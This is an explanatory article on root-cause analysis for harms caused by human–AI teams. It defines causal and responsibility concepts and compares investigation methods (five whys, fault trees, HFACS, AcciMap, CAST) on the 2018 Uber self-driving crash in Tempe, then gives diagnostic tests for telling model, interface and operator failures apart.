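# Root-cause analysis of harms involving human–AI teams

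## What counts as the cause when a person and an AI system decide together?

Root-cause analysis means working back from a harmful event to the conditions that produced it, so that people can change those conditions before the event recurs. Aviation authorities, hospitals, space agencies and manufacturers all use it. A human–AI team is one or more people and an AI or automated system whose combined work produces a decision, such as a radiologist reading scans with a detection program or an officer choosing targets from a list that software has ranked. When such a team does harm, investigators have to work out what the people, the software and, usually, several organisations behind them each contributed to the decision.

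### The decision chain

The decision chain is the series of steps from input data through model, interface, operator and decision-maker to the action that caused harm. In an invented example, a delivery crew uses a phone navigation app whose map (the input data) still shows Mill Lane as a two-way street, although the council made it one-way in the spring. The routing program (the model) computes the quickest route, which goes down Mill Lane. The phone's screen (the interface) shows the route as a blue line and the date of the last map update in small grey type. The driver's mate reads the screen and calls out the turn. She is the operator, the person who reads the system's output and acts on it or passes it on. The driver is the decision-maker, the person with authority to act on what the operator passes on. He turns left past a no-entry sign half hidden by a tree (the action), and the van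 knocks down a cyclist coming the other way (the harm).

The number of people in the chain varies. A lone driver with a phone is both operator and decision-maker, while a military targeting cell may put several analysts between the software and the commander. The division of work between people and machines varies too. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) builds on an older scheme in which a combined system acquires information, analyses it, decides what to do and carries out the action. Designers can automate each of these functions to any degree. In the van, the phone does most of the acquiring and analysing and the crew do the rest; in a self-driving car, software performs all four functions while a person watches. An investigator has to establish who or what was performing each function at the time before asking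 which one went wrong.

### Proximate causes, contributing factors and root causes

The proximate cause is the last event or act that led directly to the harm. In the van example, it is the driver's turn into Mill Lane. NASA (2017) adds in its rules for investigating mishaps that removing or changing a proximate cause would have prevented the outcome. That condition is a counterfactual test of whether the harm would still have occurred if one element had been different.

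A root cause is an underlying condition whose removal would have prevented the harm or made it much less likely. A harm may have several root causes. In the van case, one candidate is the delivery firm's decision to buy a map licence with a single update a year.

Investigators call much of what remains a "contributing factor", but official definitions of the term differ. NASA defines it as something that may have helped to bring about the event but whose removal would not, by itself, have prevented it. Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation, has a broader definition. *Removal of causes in final reports*, a position paper from the airline pilots' federation, IFALPA, quotes it as anything whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. The tree in front of the sign clearly qualifies under Annex 13, but under NASA's definition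 the answer depends on whether the driver would have stopped if he had seen the sign, which may be impossible to establish.

NASA's definition of a root cause is also narrower than the ordinary one. A root cause must be an organisational factor, such as a budget, a training policy or a management decision, and investigators should continue the analysis until they have identified organisational factors or exhausted the data. Under this definition, a defective model or an inattentive operator cannot be a root cause, and each must have an organisational cause. The rule makes investigators look for earlier causes, but it also determines in advance what kind of root cause they will find.

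Some safety researchers reject the term "root cause". Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist, argues in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* that there is no such thing as a root or primary cause, because accidents result from many factors that are each necessary but only sufficient together. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a workshop report that applies aviation practice to computer security, prefers "contributing factors" for similar reasons. Much of this objection is to speaking of a single cause, and NASA also expects an outcome to usually have several root causes. The objection does count against any inquiry that picks one of the factors and calls it *the* cause.

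The NESS condition from legal theory states Dekker's point more exactly. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adopts this condition, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. The out-of-date map, the mate's call, the driver's turn, the approaching cyclist and the background conditions were together enough to produce the collision. Without the map, the rest of that set would not have been enough, so the map is a cause. The turn is a cause for the same reason, and the condition does not rank causes.

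The NESS condition also handles cases where the simple counterfactual test fails. Suppose the firm's printed route sheet contained the same mistake, and the mate would have followed the sheet if the app had sent her elsewhere. Correcting the app's map alone would not have stopped the van from turning into Mill Lane, so the simple test does not count the map as a cause. If she had been following the sheet, with the app as a backup, the test would have excluded the sheet for the same reason. Under the NESS condition, the map is still a cause because it belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient without the sheet.

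### What can fail, and where

Causes also differ by their place in the chain. The table defines five types. Some of its examples change the van story to show each type on its own.

| Type | Definition | Example in the van |
|---|---|---|
| Input failure | The data that reached the model or the operator were wrong, missing or out of date | The map shows Mill Lane as two-way |
| Model failure | The system gave an output that was wrong by its specification, given the input it received | The map is correct, and the program still routes the van against the traffic |
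| Interface failure | The system held information but did not show it, or showed it so that a competent operator would probably miss or misread it | The age of the map appears only in small grey type |
| Operator failure | The operator had usable information, time and authority, and still acted in a way that competent peers would not | The app displays a clear one-way warning, and the mate calls the turn anyway |
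| Organisational factor | A choice about staffing, training, rules, pace or procurement made a failure elsewhere in the chain more likely | The firm buys one map update a year and sets a schedule that leaves no time to check a route |

In the original story, the model worked as designed. It found the quickest route through the streets as the map showed them, so retraining or replacing it would leave the next van in the same danger. A wrong output is therefore weak evidence of a model failure until someone has checked the input.

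The words "by its specification" are harder to apply to machine learning than to a routing program. Porter and colleagues point out that developers often under-specify machine-learning systems, which learn to reach a goal without explicit instructions for doing so. If nobody wrote down how a scan-reading program should treat a rare anatomy, an investigator may have no standard for calling its output wrong. The missing specification is then a finding about the developer's or the buyer's choices more than about the program.

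Operator failure has the strictest definition of the five. The operator must have had the necessary information, time and authority, and if any of these was missing, the investigator has to look elsewhere in the chain. The definition also compares the operator with competent peers, because if most trained people would have misread the same screen, the screen is a better explanation than the operator.

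Many discussions cover only three of these types, which are failures of the model, the interface and the operator. This split is useful as a first step because each type involves different evidence (the system's outputs, the display or the person's conduct) and a different repair. But it has no place for the stale map or the firm's schedule. An investigator would probably attribute the map to the model, and would either leave out the schedule or record its effects as the mate's carelessness.

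Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, give reason to think such omissions matter. They reviewed work in healthcare, journalism, education, management and defence, and concluded that many failures of collaboration come from interacting social and technical conditions rather than isolated technical defects. One cascade they describe starts before anyone uses the system, when an organisation leaves it unclear who has authority over what or reduces people's role to clicking through outputs. Those people then grow complacent and lose track of the situation. If harm follows, "the operator missed it" would be accurate but would explain very little. The review is a synthesis of other studies, and its model of how risks interact has not yet been tested empirically, so it cannot show what proportion of harms begins this way.

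### Four questions that inquiries merge

After a harm, people want to know what happened, who or what contributed to it, who had a duty to prevent it, and who is liable. They often use the word "responsible" for all of the last three.

Porter and colleagues distinguish several senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being a cause of the event. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. They add moral responsibility, which requires that the person could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

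Causal responsibility is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the cyclist would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury fell within the scope of the duty. The mate's call helped cause the collision, but whether she had any duty to check the street signs depends on what her job was. The firm may have to pay for the driver's negligence because it employs him, a rule called vicarious liability, so who pays doesn't reliably show who contributed most.

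Software can be a cause of harm and can have tasks, but on the prevailing view it cannot hold duties or be liable, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. An inquiry into causes may properly end with a finding about the model, but an inquiry into liability must extend to the people and institutions that built, bought or used it.

Safety investigators follow rules meant to keep causation separate from fault. Under *Nature of investigation*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the National Transportation Safety Board does not investigate to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". Annex 13, issued by the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, attaches a similar disclaimer to its definition of causes. A meeting at ICAO recommended that final reports list both the immediate causes and the deeper systemic ones.

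Others doubt that a disclaimer is enough. The pilots' federation wants final reports to leave out causes, and NHS England has advised investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all, because it is associated with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, because causing a harm is only one condition of being liable for it. An investigator who avoids the word also still makes a causal claim when recommending a change to prevent another death.

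Role and causal responsibility differ most for operators. Douer and Meyer define role responsibility as the duties an organisation assigns to the operator, and causal responsibility as the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. They give three reasons why the two may not match. The operator may have the duty without the authority to carry it out. The system may be too opaque or too highly automated to control, even for someone with full authority. Or the outcome may depend on chance, so that an operator who is free to override every output still has little effect on how often things go wrong, given how the machine and its surroundings behave. In all three situations, a court may hold the operator fully responsible for a harm to which he or she contributed very little. Douer and Meyer also propose a formula for the size of the operator's contribution.

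*What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, calls such a person a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. Porter and colleagues suggest examining the duty before asking whether the operator met it. A duty should be clear, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Requiring the driver of an automated car to take over instantly does not meet that standard, and a driver who fails to do so has not necessarily performed worse than competent peers would.

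### Error as a conclusion and error as a starting point

Investigators who agree on all these definitions may still disagree about what to do when they find a human mistake. Dekker describes an old view and a new view. In the old view, complex systems are basically safe and unreliable people endanger them, so the investigator looks for the bad judgement and stops there, giving "human error" as the cause. In the new view, the mistake is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, so the investigator starts from the mistake and tries to discover why the person's actions made sense at the time, given what the person could see and was trying to do. Hindsight bias makes this difficult for an investigator who already knows the outcome.

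One of Dekker's cases is a VIP jet that pitched violently during its descent, killing seven passengers who had not strapped in. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had dismissed a warning light for the pitch control system as a false alarm. The pilots had also not switched on the seatbelt sign from the top of the descent, although the procedures recommended it. An inquiry that took the old view could stop at the pilots' actions.

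Dekker adds that the aircraft had been flying with the fault for a long time, so the light had been on during many uneventful flights. No checklist covered the light, and the remedy, slowing below 260 knots, was not written in any manual or anywhere in the cockpit. As for the seatbelt sign, passengers on such jets hold meetings and work during the flight, and the person in the back usually employs the pilot. In the terms of the table, the crew lacked usable information about the light and may have lacked practical authority over the cabin. A replacement crew would have faced the same light with no better information. Dekker chose the case to make his argument, so it cannot show how often a second look makes the people involved seem less at fault.

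The standard objection is that an investigator can always find a reason why conduct made sense, and that real negligence is then blamed on "the system". Doctors have pressed this objection hardest. *Don't Just Blame the System* (2024) grants that systems thinking has improved patient safety, and credits computerised drug ordering alone with saving thousands of lives. But it objects to the "blame free culture" that policymakers have built on systems thinking. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, argues that "no blame" suits many errors but not a clinician's failure to follow reasonable safety standards.

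In *The systems approach to medicine*, Dekker and Leveson replied that critics were attacking a misunderstanding of the systems approach. They argued that the approach does not mean seeking explanations outside individual people, and that "blaming the system" is as much a mistake as giving people a procedure and expecting safety to follow. Philip Levitt, the physician whose newspaper article had prompted their reply, was unpersuaded. In *Challenging the systems approach*, he addressed why rates of harm to patients were not improving. Dekker and Leveson answered him in *The bad apple theory won't work* (2014).

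The reply addresses the charge that systems thinkers ignore individuals, but it leaves open who should be accountable for what. Some patient-safety managers use decision tools that sort conduct into kinds deserving consolation, coaching or punishment. Dekker has criticised these tools for treating some acts as culpable in themselves. He also holds that an explanation is unfinished if it still depends on someone's negligence or complacency. Wachter could accept that as advice about explanation and still want sanctions for a clinician who ignores a reasonable rule, since whether to sanction someone is a separate question from why the harm occurred. The two disagree about whether sanctions make future patients safer, and Dekker argues that they change little while working conditions stay the same.

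Investigators can record negligence and continue looking for other causes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Porter and colleagues consider the driver certainly negligent and the company's engineering failures well documented. Prosecutors did not charge the Uber unit that ran the car. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and she alone carried criminal liability for the death.

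## What do the standard investigation methods find in the same crash?

The Arizona crash is a good case for comparing investigation methods because Uber's test car recorded most of what happened. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a modified Volvo XC90 struck and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was using the car to test driving software on a fixed route, and the software was steering, braking and accelerating. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road, decide when an emergency required her to take over, and then do so.

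The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's sensor data with video from inside and outside the car. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (also 2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight investigation methods to the crash to see which would suit a British road investigation body. They finished before the NTSB's final report came out and relied on a short preliminary report and news stories, so some of their facts are wrong. Where the two accounts differ, this section uses the NTSB's facts.

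### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. From then on the classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
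| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch; otherwise moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
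| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible, and the software holds back braking |
| About 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds as the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

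The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was to continue along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg's class changed so often that the software rarely had past positions to use, and when it did, it treated her as travelling in the same direction as the traffic.

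The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere only from a person's measured speed and direction, and only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

Uber had also restricted the braking. When avoiding a collision needed harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed, the software waited one second before doing anything. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the wait began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the crash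 altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber designed its system to switch both off whenever its software was driving. According to the two companies, the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

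### The operator and the company

The operator had placed her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated from the video that she was looking down there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators log events, but it recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

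The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. When she began training, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. In the autumn of 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person after installing the tablet, which made logging simpler. The change also let Uber run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

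Uber banned phone use in the cars and had a camera pointed at the operator. Supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash.

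Uber ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road testing. Its software was not designed to predict that pedestrians would cross away from crosswalks, although the company knew that they did. Its operator training simulated such crossings with motorised dummies on a closed track, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians who crossed this way.

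### Five whys

The five whys, a technique best known from Toyota's factories, is the simplest of the standard methods. The investigator asks why the event happened, asks why again about the answer, and continues for about five rounds. One chain for Tempe might run like this:

1. Why did the car hit Herzberg? The operator did not brake or steer in time.
2. Why not? She was looking at her phone.
3. Why was she looking at it? After many uneventful trips, she had probably stopped treating the car as something that needed watching.
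4. Why did the company not notice? Supervisors rarely reviewed the video.
5. Why not? Nobody at Uber ATG had the management of testing risk as a sole responsibility.

This takes minutes and gets from a phone to an organisational factor, but it leaves out the software. If the first answer is "the car did not brake", the chain goes through the late prediction, the discarded positions and the missing goal for pedestrians, and ends with a company that had not assessed its software's known limits, without mentioning the operator. Both chains end at Uber's management of risk, but they suggest different repairs along the way.

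The method has no test for the links between answers either. The step from the fourth answer to the fifth assumes that a safety manager would have ordered regular video reviews, which is plausible but unproven. Apart from the number in its name, nothing in the method prevents an investigator from stopping at the second answer and reporting that the cause was a phone.

### Fault trees

A fault tree can show both chains at once. The analyst puts the harm at the top and works downwards, joining each event to the events that produced it. The events are joined by an OR gate if any one of them would have been enough, and by an AND gate if all of them had to occur. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962, and engineers also use it before anything has gone wrong, to find which combinations of failures would bring a system down. Such a combination is called a cut set, and it is minimal if every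 failure in it is needed.

Stanton and colleagues drew a tree with three main branches. Herzberg crossed where she did, automatic emergency braking did not act, and the operator intervened too late. Since they were describing an event that had already happened, they used only AND gates:

Collision = (crossing at that point) AND (no emergency braking) AND (late intervention by the operator)

An AND gate implies that removing any one branch would have prevented the collision. The final report has evidence for two of the branches. Volvo simulated the crash with its factory systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, though, and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to respond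 to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing body, supported the simulation with a track test, in which the same car model either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

For the operator's branch, the NTSB measured sight lines and braking distances at the scene. An attentive driver coming out of the bend would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash. So the operator's inattention and the disabled Volvo brakes both pass the counterfactual test.

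However, the second branch needs splitting because the car had two separate braking systems. Uber's software could brake, within its limits, but was designed to hold back. Volvo's braking system was off and was never called on. Stanton and colleagues instead describe the Uber software as calling for emergency braking that its engineers had disabled. A corrected tree would put both systems below "no emergency braking", joined by another AND gate.

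Drawing the tree this way makes it easier to judge the one-second wait, which is probably the most disturbing item in the timeline. The wait began 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision already required more braking than the software's limits allowed. Removing only the wait would therefore not have prevented the collision, though it might have made the impact slightly less severe. The software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, and at that rate 1.2 seconds of braking would have reduced the car's speed by about 8 mph. Because the car was already slowing for a planned turn, it would have hit her at a speed in the low to middle thirties instead of 39 mph.

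The late prediction seems to have mattered far more, though the evidence is again a company's test of its own product. Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's past positions and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

Fault trees work less well at their lower levels. Stanton and colleagues suggest that the operator was watching a show because of eight-hour shifts of repetitive work, being alone in the car, and complacency about the automation. They say these were "probably" the reasons, but the AND gate makes each one a necessary condition. The eight-hour shift is a poor candidate, because the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Being alone made distraction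 more likely but not certain, which a binary gate cannot represent. The tree also doesn't show influences between branches. For example, removing the second person took away both a second observer and someone who might have told the operator to put her phone down.

The tree places the operator beside the braking systems and the pedestrian, and gives all the branches equal standing. In this respect it depicts the NESS condition, showing one sufficient set with unranked members.

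### Swiss cheese and HFACS

James Reason's Swiss cheese model pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them. Harm gets through when the holes line up. At Tempe the slices would include the driving software, the Volvo's automatic braking, the operator, a second person in the car and the review of video. Uber had disabled the automatic braking and removed the second person, and it rarely reviewed the video.

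The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns the picture into a checklist. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it for aviation. An analyst sorts each failure into one of four levels, each of which has named subcategories. Stanton and colleagues coded the crash as follows:

| HFACS level | Failures they placed there |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The pedestrian did not use the crossing; the operator lost awareness of the road; the operator allegedly watched a show |
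| Preconditions for unsafe acts | A paved area looked like a crossing; signs were unlit; Uber disabled Volvo's safety system; the software misclassified the obstacle; the pedestrian was intoxicated; the operator had conflicting tasks |
| Unsafe supervision | Uber gave the operator too many tasks; its plans did not identify drivers' risky behaviour |
| Organisational influences | Uber did not identify risky behaviour in the test programme |

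The levels in HFACS make the analyst look for causes higher in the organization than the operator, and its fixed categories allow comparison across many accidents. If the HFACS tables from twenty test-car crashes all had entries under supervision, a regulator would see that supervision problems recur, which no single report could show.

The NTSB's final report conflicts with some of this coding. Stanton and colleagues listed overtasking because the operator had to watch the road, the instruments and the tablet and also make notes. But for the last 19 minutes the tablet displayed nothing that needed her input. The NTSB accepts that the switch to one person made the job more demanding in general, but during those 19 minutes she had, if anything, too little to do. The final report also supports a stronger entry at the supervision level, the HFACS subcategory for failing to correct a known problem,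 because the company had caught 18 people breaking its phone rule.

It is harder to decide where the software belongs. HFACS was developed for crews operating machines, so it reserves the bottom level for unsafe acts by people. The software's misclassification is therefore coded under "technological environment", alongside bad lighting, as a background condition for the operator's mistake. But the software was driving the car, choosing its speed and path, and the operator's task was to correct it. Coding the software as part of her surroundings treats her conduct as the event to be explained and everything else as the explanation. That structure was reasonable for an ordinary aircraft accident, but it distorts this one.

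The ladder is also designed for a single organisation. Uber did not supervise Herzberg, and the paved area on the median belonged to the city of Tempe, yet both are on the same ladder as Uber's managers. The basic form of HFACS stops at the company, so it has no level for the state or federal government. Later versions add one.

### AcciMap

AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen published in 1997, treats safety as the joint product of everyone from the worker to the legislature, each adapting to pressures such as cost and competition. The analyst first draws an Actor Map of everyone who shares responsibility for safety, then asks what each actor did or failed to do. The analyst puts the answers in boxes on a chart, with a row for each level of the system, and draws arrows to show which influenced which.

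Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash at eight levels, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom to international influences at the top. They identified 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. Some of these would be hard to find with the other methods. Uber had planned to test in California, but regulators there revoked its vehicle registrations in a dispute over permits. The governor of Arizona then encouraged the company to test in his state. Companies were competing to be first with a fully autonomous car, and there was no national or international standard for testing one.

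This chart also includes the operator's glance at her phone, in the second row from the bottom. The chart led to 21 possible recommendations, covering every level. They include requiring permits for road testing, putting two people in each car with dual controls, building a fence along the median, and putting phones in the glovebox before the car moves.

Analysts can easily draw arrows on an AcciMap that are hard to check. *Actor Map and AcciMap*, a conference paper by Stanton and Salmon on the same crash, describes the broader influences as "necessary for the collision to occur", but the evidence for that is much weaker at the top of the chart than at the bottom. Investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had to brake, but they could not test whether an international testing standard would have prevented the crash. The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no process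 to review applications for tests, and wanted other states to adopt one, but acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules improve safety.

AcciMap is also better for recording decisions than for explaining them. An analyst can note in a box that Uber moved to one operator per car, but has to ask a different kind of question to find out what the managers knew and why the change looked safe to them.

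### CAST

Investigators using Nancy Leveson's method, Causal Analysis using Systems Theory (CAST), ask that question of every party. CAST rests on her accident model, STAMP, which treats safety as a matter of control. Controllers have to keep a process within safe limits, which Leveson calls constraints, and accidents happen when constraints are missing or not enforced. A controller can be a person, a program or an institution. Each acts on a picture of the process and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate.

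The analyst begins with the harm and the hazard behind it, and states the constraint that should have prevented it. For Tempe this might be that a test car must not drive into a person on the road, whatever its software makes of that person. The next step is a diagram of who controlled whom. The analyst then takes each controller in turn and asks what it was supposed to enforce, what it did, what it had wrong about the process, and what feedback would have corrected it. Remedies come last. Filling this in from the NTSB's evidence gives something like the following:

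| Controller | What it had to enforce | What was wrong in its picture | Missing or unused feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Keep clear of people and objects | It treated Herzberg as a series of new objects, most of them stationary or moving with traffic | It discarded her earlier positions at each change of class |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | She apparently assumed that the car could manage without her | The only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |
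| Uber ATG managers | Keep operators attentive and cover the software's known limits | They relied on operators to catch whatever the software missed | Supervisors had video of the operators and rarely watched it |
| Arizona | Allow only tests with adequate safeguards | It had no plan from Uber to judge | It required no application for tests with a person in the car |
| Federal road safety agency (NHTSA) | Set vehicle safety standards | It relied on developers to assess themselves | Its safety reports were voluntary, and Uber published its first after the crash |

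The second and third rows conflict. Uber's managers relied on the operator to catch the software's failures, but she behaved as though the software would make up for her own inattention. Neither the managers nor the operator had feedback that would have exposed the mistake in time. HFACS would record these as separate failures at separate levels, while CAST focuses on the relation between them. CAST also accommodates software easily, because it treats a program with a faulty model of the road as a controller like any other.

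Stanton and colleagues reached a different result with the same method. They found failures at every level, "to do mainly with control rather than feedback". That was a fair reading of the preliminary report, but the final report describes several failures of feedback: unwatched video, an alert that came too late to use, and software that discarded its own observations. The difference shows the risk of using any of these methods early, because the diagrams look just as complete when the evidence is incomplete.

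CAST also has drawbacks. It takes time and detailed knowledge of the system, and it assumes a hierarchy, but Volvo and Uber, for instance, were not in one. It also requires knowing what people believed. The operator's account conflicted with the tablet's records, so her row in the table is inferred from what she did. The NTSB made a similar inference when it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system that rarely fails.

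In this analysis, the operator is in the middle of the structure because she controlled the car and Uber was supposed to control the conditions in which she did so. This doesn't excuse her, since she had been told not to use a phone and had a clear view of the road. But her position means the analyst also has to record what was supposed to keep her attention on the road for hours at a time. At Uber ATG, that was a written rule and an instruction to hover her hands over the wheel.

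### Do analysts using the same method agree?

A method is reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst on another day, reach the same result with it, and valid if that result identifies the real causes. The usual test of reliability would be to have several trained analysts separately apply the same method to the same file, then count how often their findings match. Stanton and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind when they rated the eight methods. For most of them, they found "scant, if any, information about reliability and validity", although they consider these arguably the most important criteria a method should meet.

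HFACS should produce more agreement between analysts than AcciMap because its analysts choose from a fixed list, whereas AcciMap analysts choose which actors and events to include. Classification schemes exist for AcciMaps of lorry crashes and outdoor recreation, and Stanton and colleagues recommend developing one for light vehicles. However, a fixed list only helps with agreement. Two analysts who both file the driving software under "technological environment" will agree, but both may be misled about its part in the crash.

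The disabled Volvo brakes give some idea of how much choice analysts have in classifying a factor. The HFACS table lists them as a precondition for an unsafe act. The recommendations drawn from the AcciMap assign them to technical and operational management. In the CAST analysis they appear twice, once because Volvo allowed the change and once because Uber's training did not guard against it. Some of this variation is unavoidable because the methods have different levels, but that does not explain the two entries within CAST. The same team did all three analyses using the same facts.

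Stanton and colleagues nevertheless recommended AcciMap, which did best overall against their criteria. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), the sponsor's edition of the study, describes the comparison as based on expert judgement. The researchers did the analyses and then rated the methods themselves. One set of criteria was Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen, of which AcciMap covered six. Rasmussen also invented AcciMap, and the researchers concede that the high score is perhaps no surprise. The ranking is informed advice about which method is practical and broad in scope, but it is not evidence that a second team would draw the same map.

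### The official cause and the criminal case

The NTSB did not structure its conclusions around any one of these methods. Under US practice, it must determine a probable cause, and it lists contributing factors separately.

| NTSB category | Finding |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | The operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip |
| Contributing factors at Uber ATG | Inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture |
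| Other contributing factors | The impaired pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk; Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently |

The probable cause is close to the second answer in the first chain of whys. Under NASA's rules, described in the previous section, the operator's distraction could only have been a proximate cause, and the root cause would have come from the second row. The formal statement doesn't mention the software's changing classifications, the suppressed braking or the disabled Volvo systems by name. It covers them only under Uber's poor assessment of risk, though the NTSB discusses them in its findings. A reader who saw only the first row would not learn that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her.

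By contrast, none of the six recommendations is addressed to operators. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and one to Uber ATG, which the NTSB told to finish building a safety management system. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement attributing "complacency" to the company as well as the operator. He wrote that Uber had dropped the second person because everything was going so well.

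In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green explains that Tempe police reconstructed the crash to answer a narrower question, whether it was avoidable. If an attentive driver would have hit Herzberg anyway, the operator's distraction would have had no legal importance. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided her. The operator's guilty plea to endangerment was the only conviction.

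Volvo's simulation suggests that Uber could also have prevented the crash, since the car would probably have missed Herzberg if the company had left the factory automatic braking on. Criminal liability takes more than causation, so this doesn't show that prosecutors should have charged Uber. But a test of whether the crash was avoidable covers only the person or system an investigator applies it to, and the police applied it to the driver in their reconstruction.

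## How can an investigator tell whether the model, the interface or the operator failed?

The methods applied to the Tempe crash help to organize existing findings. To reach a finding such as "the interface failed", an investigator has to test it against evidence. Five tests cover most of what needs checking. The investigator checks whether the input matched actual conditions, reruns the model on that input, establishes what the screen showed, asks whether competent peers would have acted the same way, and checks how much time and authority the operator had and which rules applied. The order matters because each result affects how to interpret the next.

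An invented railway example shows how the tests work. An inspection train sends ultrasound into the rails and records the echoes. A model uses the echoes to grade each stretch of rail as intact or cracked. An inspector reads the grades on a screen and sends a list of cracked rails to a maintenance manager, who decides which lines to close. A rail that the model graded as intact then breaks under a freight train.

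### The five tests

The investigator starts with the broken rail. If a laboratory finds an old crack in it, the investigator looks for that crack in the echoes from the last inspection. If a dirty probe left a gap in the recording at that spot, this is an input failure, because neither the model nor the inspector ever had the information. It is also an input failure if the crack formed after the inspection, because the recording was accurate at the time but out of date by the night of the derailment.

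If the crack does appear in the echoes, the investigator replays the recording through the same version of the model with the same settings. The model has failed if it grades the rail as sound again and its specification requires it to flag a crack of that size. If it flags the crack this time, the investigator cannot yet tell whether the model failed, because somebody may have updated the software or the recording may have changed before it reached the model. Some models give different outputs for identical input, so the investigator should replay the recording many times and report how often the error recurs.

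Replaying the input through a newer version of the software, as Uber did for the Tempe crash, gives evidence about a repair, not about how reliably the original software would have failed. Any replay depends on someone having kept the input, the version and the settings.

The investigator then establishes what the screen showed and when. The data in the computer do not reliably show this. Suppose the model gave the cracked rail only a 55 percent chance of being sound, and the software turns anything above 50 percent into a green tick. The low figure would have warned the inspector, who saw only the tick. A warning can also come too late to use, as the alert in the Uber car did.

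The fourth test is what safety investigators call the substitution test. The investigator shows the same screen, at the same pace, to other trained inspectors who do not know what happened. If most of them also pass the rail as sound, the investigator should examine the screen or the job. If nearly all of them stop and open the echoes, the original inspector's conduct needs explaining.

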